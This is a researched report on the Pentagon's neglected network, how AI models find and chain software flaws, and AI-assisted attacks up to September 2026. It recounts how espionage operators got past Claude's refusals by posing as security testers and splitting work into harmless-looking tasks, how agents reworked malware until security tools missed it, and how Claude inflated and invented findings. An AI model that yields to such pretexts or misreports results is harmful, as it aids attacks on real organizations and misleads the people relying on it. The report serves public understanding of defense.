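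Stanton's written statement for the same hearing had a very different tone. He described a "fundamental transformation" of the DODIN's design, the way his forces defend it and the training of the people who run it. He did not mention technical debt or neglected upkeep, and he discussed the old network only as something his programs were replacing. He wrote that a common standard would reduce "an immense and varied attack surface", and that commanders who need a network for a particular mission can spend months building it from scratch.

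Stanton may have had different aims in March and September. In March he was asking a committee for its continued support, which gave him a reason to emphasize progress. He may also have been more candid in the classified session that senators held with the witnesses that afternoon. A public list of the network's weakest points would help an attacker, but an officer can say that maintenance is decades behind without saying where, as Stanton did in September.

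### Official measures of the debt

Rounds's description of the debt as being of "historic proportions" was his own judgment, since neither he nor the two witnesses put a dollar figure on it in the open session in March. Davies mentioned technical debt once in her written statement, saying that bringing IT under central control would reduce it, but she gave no amount.

The closest thing to a measurement in GAO's 2025 review is its data on the retirement of old business systems. Each year the department aims to shut down or migrate every business system due for retirement, by the date in its own records. The chief information officer reported achieving 40 percent of this goal in fiscal 2023 and 67 percent in fiscal 2024. The shortfall is a direct sign of deferred work, because many systems remained past the dates set for retiring them.

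The percentages are still a rough guide because they count systems and not the risk they carry, so a forgotten scheduling tool could count for as much as a payroll system. They also leave out all old systems without a retirement date, which may be the most neglected. Some of the improvement in 2024 could have come from setting easier dates. The chief information officer's office planned to start checking the dates with each part of the department before the year began.

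Other figures do not measure the size of the debt, though they are easily mistaken for it. The $10.9 billion in GAO's review is what the department planned to spend on 24 programs, including on new software, not the cost of repairs it had postponed. The cost increases show how much more expensive some programs had become, which can happen to a new system as easily as to a neglected one.

To estimate the debt properly, the department would need a list of its hardware and software, the date support ends for each item, and the cost of replacing that item and anything that depends on it. At the March hearing, Davies suggested that even the list was incomplete. She said she had found cloud contracts "everywhere", with different authorizations, and that a planned replacement for the department's main cloud contract would finally let Stanton's staff know where all of the department's cloud computing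 was.

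## How AI finds and combines software flaws

An attacker needs only one usable route into a network, not the complete inventory that the Pentagon lacks. Between early 2025 and September 2026, AI models made it much cheaper to look for such a route.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, tracks this progress by how long a human expert would need to do the hacking tasks a model can finish alone. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released by Anthropic in September 2025, could finish 16-minute tasks in four out of five attempts. By May 2026, a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks in the set that take experts at least eight hours.

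In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The exact pace is uncertain because six tasks are a small sample and AISI had timed few people on them. The tasks are also self-contained exercises, so a model that does well on them may still fail in a working network.

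### Reading code and testing a suspicion

People used to look for flaws in large programs in two main ways. Experts could read the code, which is slow, or they could use a fuzzer, a tool that feeds the program millions of random inputs and records any that make it crash. A fuzzer can run day and night, but it may never produce the unusual combination of conditions that triggers a flaw. A language model can read code much as an expert does, and many copies can run at once.

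*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers use the model to find software flaws. They put a program and its source code in an environment with no internet connection and give the model a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first scores each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only lists fixed values might score 1, and one that handles data from the internet might score 5. Separate copies of the model then work through the files, starting with the highest scores.

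Each copy reads its file and identifies a possible flaw, such as the program never checking whether a message is too long for the space set aside for it. The copy then runs the program to test this hypothesis, revising it and trying again if necessary. It reports either no flaw or a flaw with a demonstration that others can repeat. A final copy reviews the reports and discards those describing real but trivial flaws.

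The trial runs matter because language models sometimes report flaws that don't exist. The researchers focused on errors in how programs use memory, partly because a standard checking tool can confirm them automatically. They sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found this way, and all 112 were real. Such a tool would not detect a mistake in the rules about who may open which file, so a model's report of one is harder to confirm.

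Some of the flaws were very old. Mythos Preview found one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a feature added in 1998. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The FFmpeg flaw was not critical, but both cases suggest that years of use do not make software safe.

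Crashing a program proves that it has a flaw, but an attacker also needs an *exploit*, which uses the flaw to do something the attacker wants, such as running their own commands. Models were good at finding flaws before they could write exploits. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks in early 2026, 14 of which Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high-severity. The model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to turn its Firefox findings into exploits. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's defenses, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

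A larger comparison used ExploitGym, a set of 898 already patched vulnerabilities that university researchers assembled with help from AI companies. Each model received a description and demonstration of each flaw and had two hours to write an exploit. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 on 15. The basic version of this test also had some protections switched off.

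### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it could be misused. It started a program called Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. In June it extended the program to about 150 more organizations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

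In an update on 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. It had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and the model had rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were high or critical, so the model often overrated their severity. Flaws were being found much faster than they were being repaired.

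In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and complained that Anthropic had not released the details behind its numbers. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives his view some support, reporting that weaker models in systems built for the purpose have outperformed stronger ones.

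Mozilla's experience suggests otherwise. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a later version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. The comparison was not controlled, however, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at writing exploits is much stronger, because the models were tested on the same flaws. If Schneier is right about finding flaws, the danger to old networks was already widespread before April, because other companies' customers also had models that could find them.

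### Comparing a patch with the old version

It used to take scarce experts days or weeks to study a patch and exploit the flaw it fixed, which gave system owners some time to install the patch. Of 25 publicly known vulnerabilities that the security firm Mandiant analyzed in 2020, 16 took attackers a month or more to exploit.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much faster Anthropic's models could find and trigger a flaw by studying its patch. They gave each model 18 recent security patches for the part of Firefox that runs programs on web pages, along with copies of that part from before and after each repair. The models had no internet access. A model's demonstration of a flaw counted only if it crashed the old version and left the repaired one running, which showed that the model had found the right flaw.

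Mythos Preview passed this test for 14 of the 18 patches and wrote working exploits for 8 of them. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all 8 took about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which is publicly available, passed for 11 patches but wrote only 2 exploits, so the models again differed much more in writing exploits than in locating flaws.

The researchers then tested the models on 21 vulnerabilities in the core of Microsoft Windows, for which they had no source code. The models worked from the finished program files, a partial reconstruction of the code and Microsoft's public notices. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. For eight of them, it wrote an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 triggered 15 of the flaws but completed no exploits.

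These are laboratory results, and an attacker would still have to find a target, get in as an ordinary user and avoid detection. But they show that a step that once gave defenders weeks of warning can now take hours. Even Microsoft's fairly fast automatic service for organizations typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of the machines it manages, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11. The weapons program office in GAO's 2018 study could need months just to test a patch.

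The Windows test also bears on how organizations decide which patches to postpone. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be useful to attackers. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control of the machine through one rated unlikely. A team that postponed that patch because of the rating would have made a reasonable decision based on outdated assumptions about who was looking for flaws.

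### Combining minor flaws

Suppose the supply depot has three problems. Its website reveals its staff's usernames. Its old ordering program allows unlimited password guesses. One of its servers lets any logged-in user change settings that only an administrator should control. A security team could reasonably rate each problem as minor, since a username is not a secret, guessing is slow without a username, and the server's flaw is useless to anyone without an account. But an outsider who exploits them in that order can get from the public website to control of a server.

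The order matters, because the server's flaw is no help until the attacker has a password. An attacker searching for chains of two flaws therefore has to consider "A then B" and "B then A" separately. With 20 flaws, there are 20 choices for the first step and 19 for the second, which makes 380 possible chains. With 200 flaws, there are 200 × 199, or 39,800, about a hundred times as many. The number of possible chains of three grows even faster, from 6,840 to almost 7.9 million.

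Most pairs are useless to an attacker. The two flaws may be on machines that can't reach each other, or the first may provide nothing that the second requires. The danger therefore doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the number of pairs. The attacker gains from being able to check the pairs quickly. If a person needed ten minutes to check each pair, 380 pairs would take about a week and a half of full-time work, and 39,800 would take more than three years. A hundred copies of a model, each working at the same speed as the person, would check all 39,800 in under three days.

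A skilled attacker would note what each flaw requires and what it provides, then look for matches, which is quicker than checking every pair. A model can work this way too. The number of possible pairs still helps explain why a backlog of small flaws can be more dangerous than their separate risks added together. Anthropic's procedure for finding flaws discards trivial ones, which an attacker building a chain might want to keep.

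Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities to break out of a web browser's protections, a task that Anthropic said would have taken experts weeks. It also found several flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, and combined them to turn an ordinary user into an administrator. Carlini and colleagues reported that it built another complex Linux exploit from known flaws in less than a day, for under $2,000.

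Each of these chains was confined to a single computer, and many of the flaws in them were probably serious. The most direct test of Stanton's concern would give a model a long list of low-rated problems from a large working network and count how many useful combinations it found. These tests did not do that, and the closest evidence comes from simulated networks.

### Tests on simulated networks

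A cyber range is a practice network built to be attacked. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

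Mythos Preview failed at a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. Within weeks, a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5, another company's model, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

The ranges were easier to attack than a real network. The attacker started with network access, and AISI had built in the attack route. There were no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

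Results that AISI published on 1 December 2026, almost three months after Stanton's speech, removed some of that uncertainty. They came from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the range each time they finished a run, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping attackers. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

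Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond to an intrusion, which made it easier to attack than a military network. Some Windows defenses were off for technical reasons, and a router misconfiguration let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended. The range was also small, and it had no old systems, which probably made it harder to attack than a military network.

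AI agents defending a network can greatly limit an AI attacker. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., April 2026) reports tests of an AI attacker on the same practice networks with and without AI defenders. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines when the network was undefended and none when an agent defended it. In a business scenario, the defender reduced the number of captured machines by 45 percent and made the attacker's progress three times slower. Most of the researchers worked for Alias Robotics, a security company. Their AI defenders could also change a machine's settings immediately, which people running a network that troops depend on may not be free to do.

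Companies can also limit attackers' access to the best models by refusing requests or closing accounts, but not with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, open-weight models trailed the leading models by about seven months on The Last Ones, and a long run cost roughly $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. AISI warned that the gap at the time did not show whether open models would match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

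### Why old networks are more exposed

AI models can find flaws in both new and old software, but an old network tends to keep its flaws longer and give an intruder more ways to use them.

The clearest case is software that its maker no longer supports, because its new flaws get no patch and patches for newer versions can give attackers clues. The Firefox and Windows tests did not measure how useful such clues are against older code, because the models attacked the version just before each patch. Older code may differ enough to require extra work, but attackers have plenty of time for it when no patch is coming.

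For supported software, speed matters more. Xiao and colleagues expect the greatest harm to systems that are slow or difficult to patch, such as industrial controls that can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods. Some weapons are similar because they can receive updates only at particular locations. The number of patches is also growing as defenders use AI to find flaws. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations to prepare for a wave of patches that would address "decades of technical debt". If the depot's technicians test every patch by hand, they could fall further behind even if they work faster than before.

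Inconsistent configurations also make repairs harder. If 50 bases have each set up the same server differently, a repair that works at one may break something at another, so technicians have to test it repeatedly. Each setup can also contain its own mistakes, giving an attacker more flaws to combine. The variety gives some protection because an exploit written for one base may fail at the next, but less than it did when adapting an exploit took an expert several days.

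Many older networks are also "flat": a machine inside can reach most of the others, so an intruder can use more of the possible pairs of flaws. Suppose 200 flaws are spread evenly over ten sections of a network, and the owner blocks all traffic between the sections. An intruder in one section can combine only the 20 flaws there, so the whole network has at most 10 × 380, or 3,800, usable pairs. If the network is flat, it has up to 200 × 199, or 39,800. Real sections are never perfectly separate, but zero trust can reduce the danger of chains in this way without removing any flaws.

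### Defenders can use the same tools

Defenders can run the same models on their own systems first, and they have some advantages over attackers. They can give a model the source code and a map of the network, and they don't have to hide. They can also stop a chain by fixing any one of its flaws. Limiting the number of password guesses would break the chain at the depot, even if the other two flaws remained.

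The tools can find flaws in configurations as well as code. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. It found and fixed several, including one in its cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, which people also feared at first. They are less confident about the next few years, when attackers may be able to exploit new flaws faster than organizations can repair them.

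For unsupported systems, that period could last much longer. The Windows test suggests that a model can help the owner find flaws even without the source code, but in many cases the owner would still be unable to fix them. The owner may have no legal right or safe way to alter the program, a homemade repair could stop the system from working, and the people who understood the system may have retired.

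The owner could use that knowledge to decide which machines to isolate and which to replace first. Carlini and colleagues also suggest using models to speed up the move from old systems to more secure ones. A model might help the depot rewrite its ordering program for a current operating system much faster than its technicians could alone. The depot would still have to test the new program, train its staff and get another authorization.

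## Attacks in which AI was used, up to September 2026

Attackers had been using AI agents to break into real organizations for about a year when Stanton spoke. Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies, which can study how customers use their models and close the accounts of those who misuse them.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organizations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. In its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. The report did not name the government agencies, so one of them could have been a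 defense body.

A human operator began each attack by entering a target into software the group had built to give Claude tasks and track the results. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defenses. The software also split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as checking whether a password worked.

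In one example, Claude scanned a target's systems, found a flaw that could let an attacker make a server send requests, and built and tested an exploit chain. After the operator approved the attack, Claude used the chain to get in and began looking for internal services. This took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. In another example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the contents and sorted them by intelligence value. That took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

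The first example is close to what worried Stanton, because an AI model assembled an exploit chain and used it on a real target. But Anthropic described only one of the flaws in the chain and did not say how severe any of them were, so the example doesn't show that a model can turn a list of trivial flaws into a serious break-in.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In a shorter account, the company said that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, and that Claude at its busiest made thousands of requests, often several per second.

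These figures describe the attacks themselves and probably overstate AI's share of the whole effort. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had to do it. He estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The article gives 30 or more as the number of organizations breached, but that was the number targeted. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public, so the operators had to check its results.

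Several security experts complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that it gave no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders could look for on their own networks. He also said the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things" that existing tools could detect. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited the company with disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done as well. Murray (2025) found in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that many in the industry shared her doubts about AI's role.

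The attribution to China is also hard to check. Klein said the group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he could not disclose all the evidence. The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* reports that China's foreign ministry said no evidence supported the accusation. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker could watch them, and suggested they might have wanted Washington to notice.

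Anthropic could examine Claude's activity directly, so it could judge how much of the work Claude did better than it could judge who gave the orders. The campaign is therefore stronger evidence about AI agents than about China's involvement.

### The Iran-linked search for Navy targets

On 10 September 2026, the day of Stanton's speech, Anthropic published a much longer account of misuse, covering cases it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a user with links to Iran had asked Claude to help collect and analyze public information and recommend targets among US naval forces "in the region", according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The United States was at war with Iran when the account came out.

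With Claude's help, the user wrote a program to find and track naval positions, and compiled the results into "targeting handbooks". The handbooks contained the names of US personnel, taken from the captions of public military photographs, and the codes that ships and aircraft broadcast by transponder to identify themselves. They also contained scripts for searching commercial satellite images and a list of public websites that revealed naval movements.

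None of this required anyone to enter a military network. It was targeting in the older military sense of working out where an enemy's forces are and who serves in them. It could still be very dangerous, because someone aiming a missile at a ship needs to know its position. Better network maintenance would not have prevented it, though publishing less about ships and crews might have made it harder.

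The user also had Claude compile research on flaws in shipboard systems, which is closer to Stanton's subject. Claude cataloged known vulnerabilities in satellite communication terminals, Cisco communications equipment and industrial control products. Such a list would be more useful against a poorly maintained ship than a well-maintained one. However, Anthropic's account describes no attempt to break into a ship's systems, and the list does not show that any Navy ship uses the vulnerable versions.

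Anthropic banned the account and gave its findings to government authorities. It did not identify the user or say which ships, bases or operating areas the research covered (Schuler, 2026, *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*). Outsiders therefore can't tell how accurate the handbooks were or whether anyone used them.

CBS News brought the case to a wider audience on 16 September with *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026), which attributed the claim in its headline to experts. It summarized the case as an Iran-linked adversary using Claude "to try to target U.S. naval forces". This is accurate, but "target" can also suggest an attempted hack, so a reader who saw Stanton's warning the next day could easily have taken the Iranian case as an example of what he feared.

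In another case from Anthropic's account, a Chinese-speaking group ran 13 AI agents on a schedule to download material from selected websites, including public US military and government pages such as contract postings. Other software then summarized and scored the material in the style of an intelligence report.

### Break-ins and new flaws in 2026

Some of the other cases did involve break-ins, including at organizations connected with foreign militaries. Anthropic linked one set of attacks to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments associate with Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including defense and intelligence bodies, embassies and drone manufacturers. They took e-mail from at least eight organizations, including a military education institute, and copied the mailboxes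 of at least two makers of drone components. They also stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days figuring out how it worked.

The attackers used AI agents to keep their malware hidden from security products. These products recognize malware partly by its known features, so a newly published description can force an attacker to rewrite a program. The agents checked whether security products had flagged the malware and, if so, altered, rebuilt and retested it until it passed. Defenders who rely on recognizing known malware would find it hard to keep up.

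However, the attackers mainly got in by tricking people into approving a genuine sign-in request, which gave the attackers access to their e-mail. This works even on a fully patched computer. The attackers also used stolen administrator passwords to redirect guests on hotel Wi-Fi to their own servers. Microsoft had described that method in July 2026, which gives Anthropic's account some outside support.

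The Chinese-speaking group with the 13 agents relied much more on software flaws. Two of its members, undergraduates at a university in Hunan, gave AI agents the firmware (built-in software) of devices that manage or protect network traffic. The agents partly reconstructed the code, proposed possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies of the product in a lab. In one month, one of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days. Anthropic's own researchers did much the same with Windows, but the students were not doing it to help the manufacturers.

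The group also tried to exploit such appliances at several government organizations around the world, but it is unclear how far it got. Anthropic wrote that the group's hands-on intrusions were all against victims in China, but also that the group retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

Criminals had started using AI to exploit new flaws too. In May 2026, Google described what it believed was the first zero-day exploit developed by an attacker with AI. The flaw was in a popular tool for administering computers through a web browser, and it let an attacker with a valid password skip the second step of a two-step login. It came from a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, a kind of error that a fuzzer would probably miss.

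Google had "high confidence" that the attackers had used AI because their script had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). It did not think they had used its own model, Gemini. The attackers were planning to attack many organizations at once. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and said this may have stopped them. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that the criminals' own errors had probably hindered them.

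A different attacker, a French-speaking political activist, did succeed with a previously undocumented flaw. In the spring of 2026, the activist used Claude to write and debug an exploit for WordPress, a program that runs many of the world's websites, and took control of at least four sites with it. Anthropic did not say whether Claude or the activist had found the flaw. The activist worked alone, paid for nothing because the campaign ran on stolen access keys, and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties and media organizations.

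AI also made attacks faster. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

State hackers also used AI for more routine work. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. Google also found that hackers linked to Russia had padded malware aimed at Ukrainian organizations with harmless AI-written code to disguise the malware's purpose. One program checked the computer's daylight-saving status in 32 places. But attackers mostly used AI for research and troubleshooting, as other people do. Microsoft and OpenAI had disclosed misuse of AI in 2025, including automated phishing and a tool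 for monitoring social media. Separately, AI companies have disclosed that agents they were testing reached the systems of outside organizations.

Anthropic concluded that the attacks it had studied were of familiar kinds. The attackers got in through stolen credentials, unpatched devices at the edge of a network, exposed services and phishing, and AI reduced the labor required. Patching would have closed only some of these routes.

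The attackers had also done all this without Anthropic's most capable models. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, named Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of the "cyber weapons" that worried him, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). But Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or on Claude Fable, another of its advanced models, so the documented attacks may understate what criminals and spies could do with models as strong as those in the laboratory tests.

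### What the cases leave open about the DODIN

None of these cases is a confirmed break-in at the DODIN. Their closest connections to the US military are the collection of public information and the list of known flaws in products that Navy ships might carry.

This is only weak evidence that no one has used AI to breach the Pentagon's networks. The Pentagon would have good reasons to keep a breach secret, since announcing it could warn the intruders and show other attackers where to look. Defenders may also have missed a breach, or found one without learning that AI was involved. Network records show which commands an intruder ran, but usually not whether a person or a model wrote them. Google's clues were an invented score and unusually tidy code, which a more careful attacker could have removed.

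Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but not what they do with other companies' models. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on private computers, there may be no company record of it. Anthropic also said it had chosen its most notable cases rather than typical ones, so they can't show how common such attacks are.

Secrecy does not justify assuming that a hidden AI-assisted breach took place. State hackers "have long had the upper hand, even without AI", according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), so news of a Pentagon breach would not by itself show that AI had played a part. Stanton may have known of classified cases, especially as Anthropic shares some of its findings with the government, but the public can't treat cases it has not seen as evidence.

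For 1999, the department released the number of confirmed intrusions and the share that existing guidance could have prevented. Similar figures for 2026, with the investigators' judgment of whether AI had helped the intruders, would be much more useful for judging the danger to the DODIN than case studies of other victims.

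## What Stanton said on 10 September and how it was reported

On 10 September, at the 17th annual Billington CyberSecurity Summit in Washington, Stanton talked about the condition of the DODIN's networks and what an attacker could now do to them. As far as the published accounts show, he did not describe a breach of the DODIN. Two trade publications, DefenseScoop and MeriTalk, covered the speech that day. Both printed selected quotations, so the steps of his argument are clearer than their order.

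### The argument

Stanton compared networks with weapons. Armed forces regularly check the readiness of their tanks, aircraft and ships, meaning whether they are fit to use. Stanton said that for three decades the department had not thought about its network and data in this way and had put off maintaining them.

Lawrence, in DefenseScoop, quoted Stanton as concluding that the delay was "to our potential peril", while MeriTalk quoted him as saying "to our detriment". He may have made the point twice, or one of the reporters may have misheard him. "Detriment" would mean that the neglect had already done harm, whereas "potential peril" is a danger that may never materialize. The Washington Post later quoted the "peril" version too, according to Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026).

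In the quotations from that day, Stanton did not explain the neglect, saying only that it had happened "for some reason". His comparison also implies that weapons were better maintained than the evidence suggests. In 2018, GAO's testers found that the computers inside weapons were often unprotected and that known flaws in them had not been fixed. The Pentagon could have maintained its networks exactly as it maintained its weapons, replacing worn-out parts on schedule, and still have left old software in place.

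He then said that AI had made the neglect more dangerous. Defenders used to concentrate on critical vulnerabilities, he said, but an attacker with AI can now take "relatively seemingly insignificant vulnerabilities" and "chain them together in a meaningful way". If he is right, the department can no longer safely postpone minor repairs. Published tests only partly support him, because they have not shown how often a long list of trivial flaws contains a chain an attacker could use.

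Stanton also said that zero-days had multiplied "by a factor of ten, a changed order of magnitude", and that defenders "currently" faced this. Lawrence's account gives no starting date, source or list of products for the figure, and MeriTalk's report omits it.

Chaining and zero-days call for different responses. Patching quickly removes many of the minor flaws an attacker might combine, but it does nothing about a zero-day.

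This may be why Stanton also argued that "static defenses" would fail against attackers using AI. He compared cyber operations to maneuver warfare, in which a ground force looks for a gap in the enemy's line and moves through it. A defender who never moves gives the attacker time to find the gap. On a network, a static defense might be a firewall whose rules nobody has changed since it was installed. An AI agent could try one route after another until it found one the rules allowed. Stanton wanted his forces to adopt a "maneuverist" outlook and automate more of their work, though he set strict conditions for letting AI agents change anything.

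Stanton then said that the people who run the networks could no longer put off patches or operating system upgrades. They would also have to prove periodically that they could do their jobs, just as infantry soldiers who have learned to shoot still have to return to the range and hit the target. He said initial training was "necessary but insufficient" for network operators, who should also go back to a range, presumably a practice network.

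Stanton also said that when the military deploys something new, it should take the service members who will use it to the range, so that a commander can be confident they can carry out an order. In earlier tests of the regional security stacks, operators without enough training failed to notice a simulated attack.

Stanton's demands partly conflict. He wanted operators to install updates promptly, but he also said he could not accept a configuration change he did not understand if it might cut off troops in a firefight. He was talking about changes made by AI agents, but a faulty patch could cut the same connection. Careful testing reduces that risk but takes time, which is one reason people deferred patches.

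Stanton proposed standardizing the equipment, saying cyber operators need standardized systems just as tank crews do. A patch that works at one base would then probably work at another, and a technician who moves between them wouldn't have to learn a new system.

### What he had said before

Stanton had made much of this argument three weeks earlier. On 20 August he gave the closing keynote at TechNet Augusta, a conference in Georgia at the Army's Cyber Center of Excellence, which he used to run. He spoke in detail about standardization, according to AFCEA's *DISA's Stanton* (2026). When an operating environment consists of "bespoke, unique solutions that you can't see", he said, nobody can limit the risk or work out what a change will do. He said it was a matter of "when, not if" an enemy would use AI agents against the network, and that defenders would then have no time to sort out incompatible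 data and network congestion.

Stanton's example was Lego, whose bricks have a common interface that lets a child connect them in many ways. He wanted an Army corps headquarters and an infantry division to be able to "snap in" to the networks of US Pacific Command or US Central Command when they move there. "It doesn't do that right now", he said. Allies would make this harder because they would bring their own systems. Jamison (2026), in *Paul Stanton Calls for Standardized Joint Force Networks*, reports that he also asked for gateways that could translate and secure the allies' data.

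Stanton also made his most specific proposal about upkeep in the August speech. Jamison, drawing on DISA's account, reports that Stanton criticized the department's reliance on plans of action and milestones (POAMs). A POAM lists a known weakness, the steps to fix it and the dates for completing them. Suppose a scan finds an unpatched flaw in the supply depot's ordering program. The depot can file a POAM and, if the authorizing official accepts the risk, keep using the program. If the work then slips, the documented flaw may still be open a year later.

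Stanton wanted the department to treat such flaws as deferred maintenance and make commanders account for the operational risk, which appears in no budget. The depot's commander would have to explain that an attack might stop the shipment of spare parts, much as a tank commander has to explain why a tank can't move. This would not pay for the repair.

Alliance for Fort Gordon's *DISA director at TechNet Augusta* (2026), a short summary of the speech, reports that Stanton warned that old administrative procedures and one-off network designs were adding to the danger. Jamison also reports that Stanton asked companies for AI built for particular uses at the edge of the network, where troops would use it, rather than generic products.

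Stanton had raised some of these themes even earlier. At HammerCon, a 2025 conference, he described the network as a weapon system that requires rigorous training, according to DISA (2025). He reminded the audience that nobody plans a tank mission without deciding where the tanks will refuel, and said they should plan for data the same way. In his written testimony of March 2026, he called the whole DODIN a "critical weapons system".

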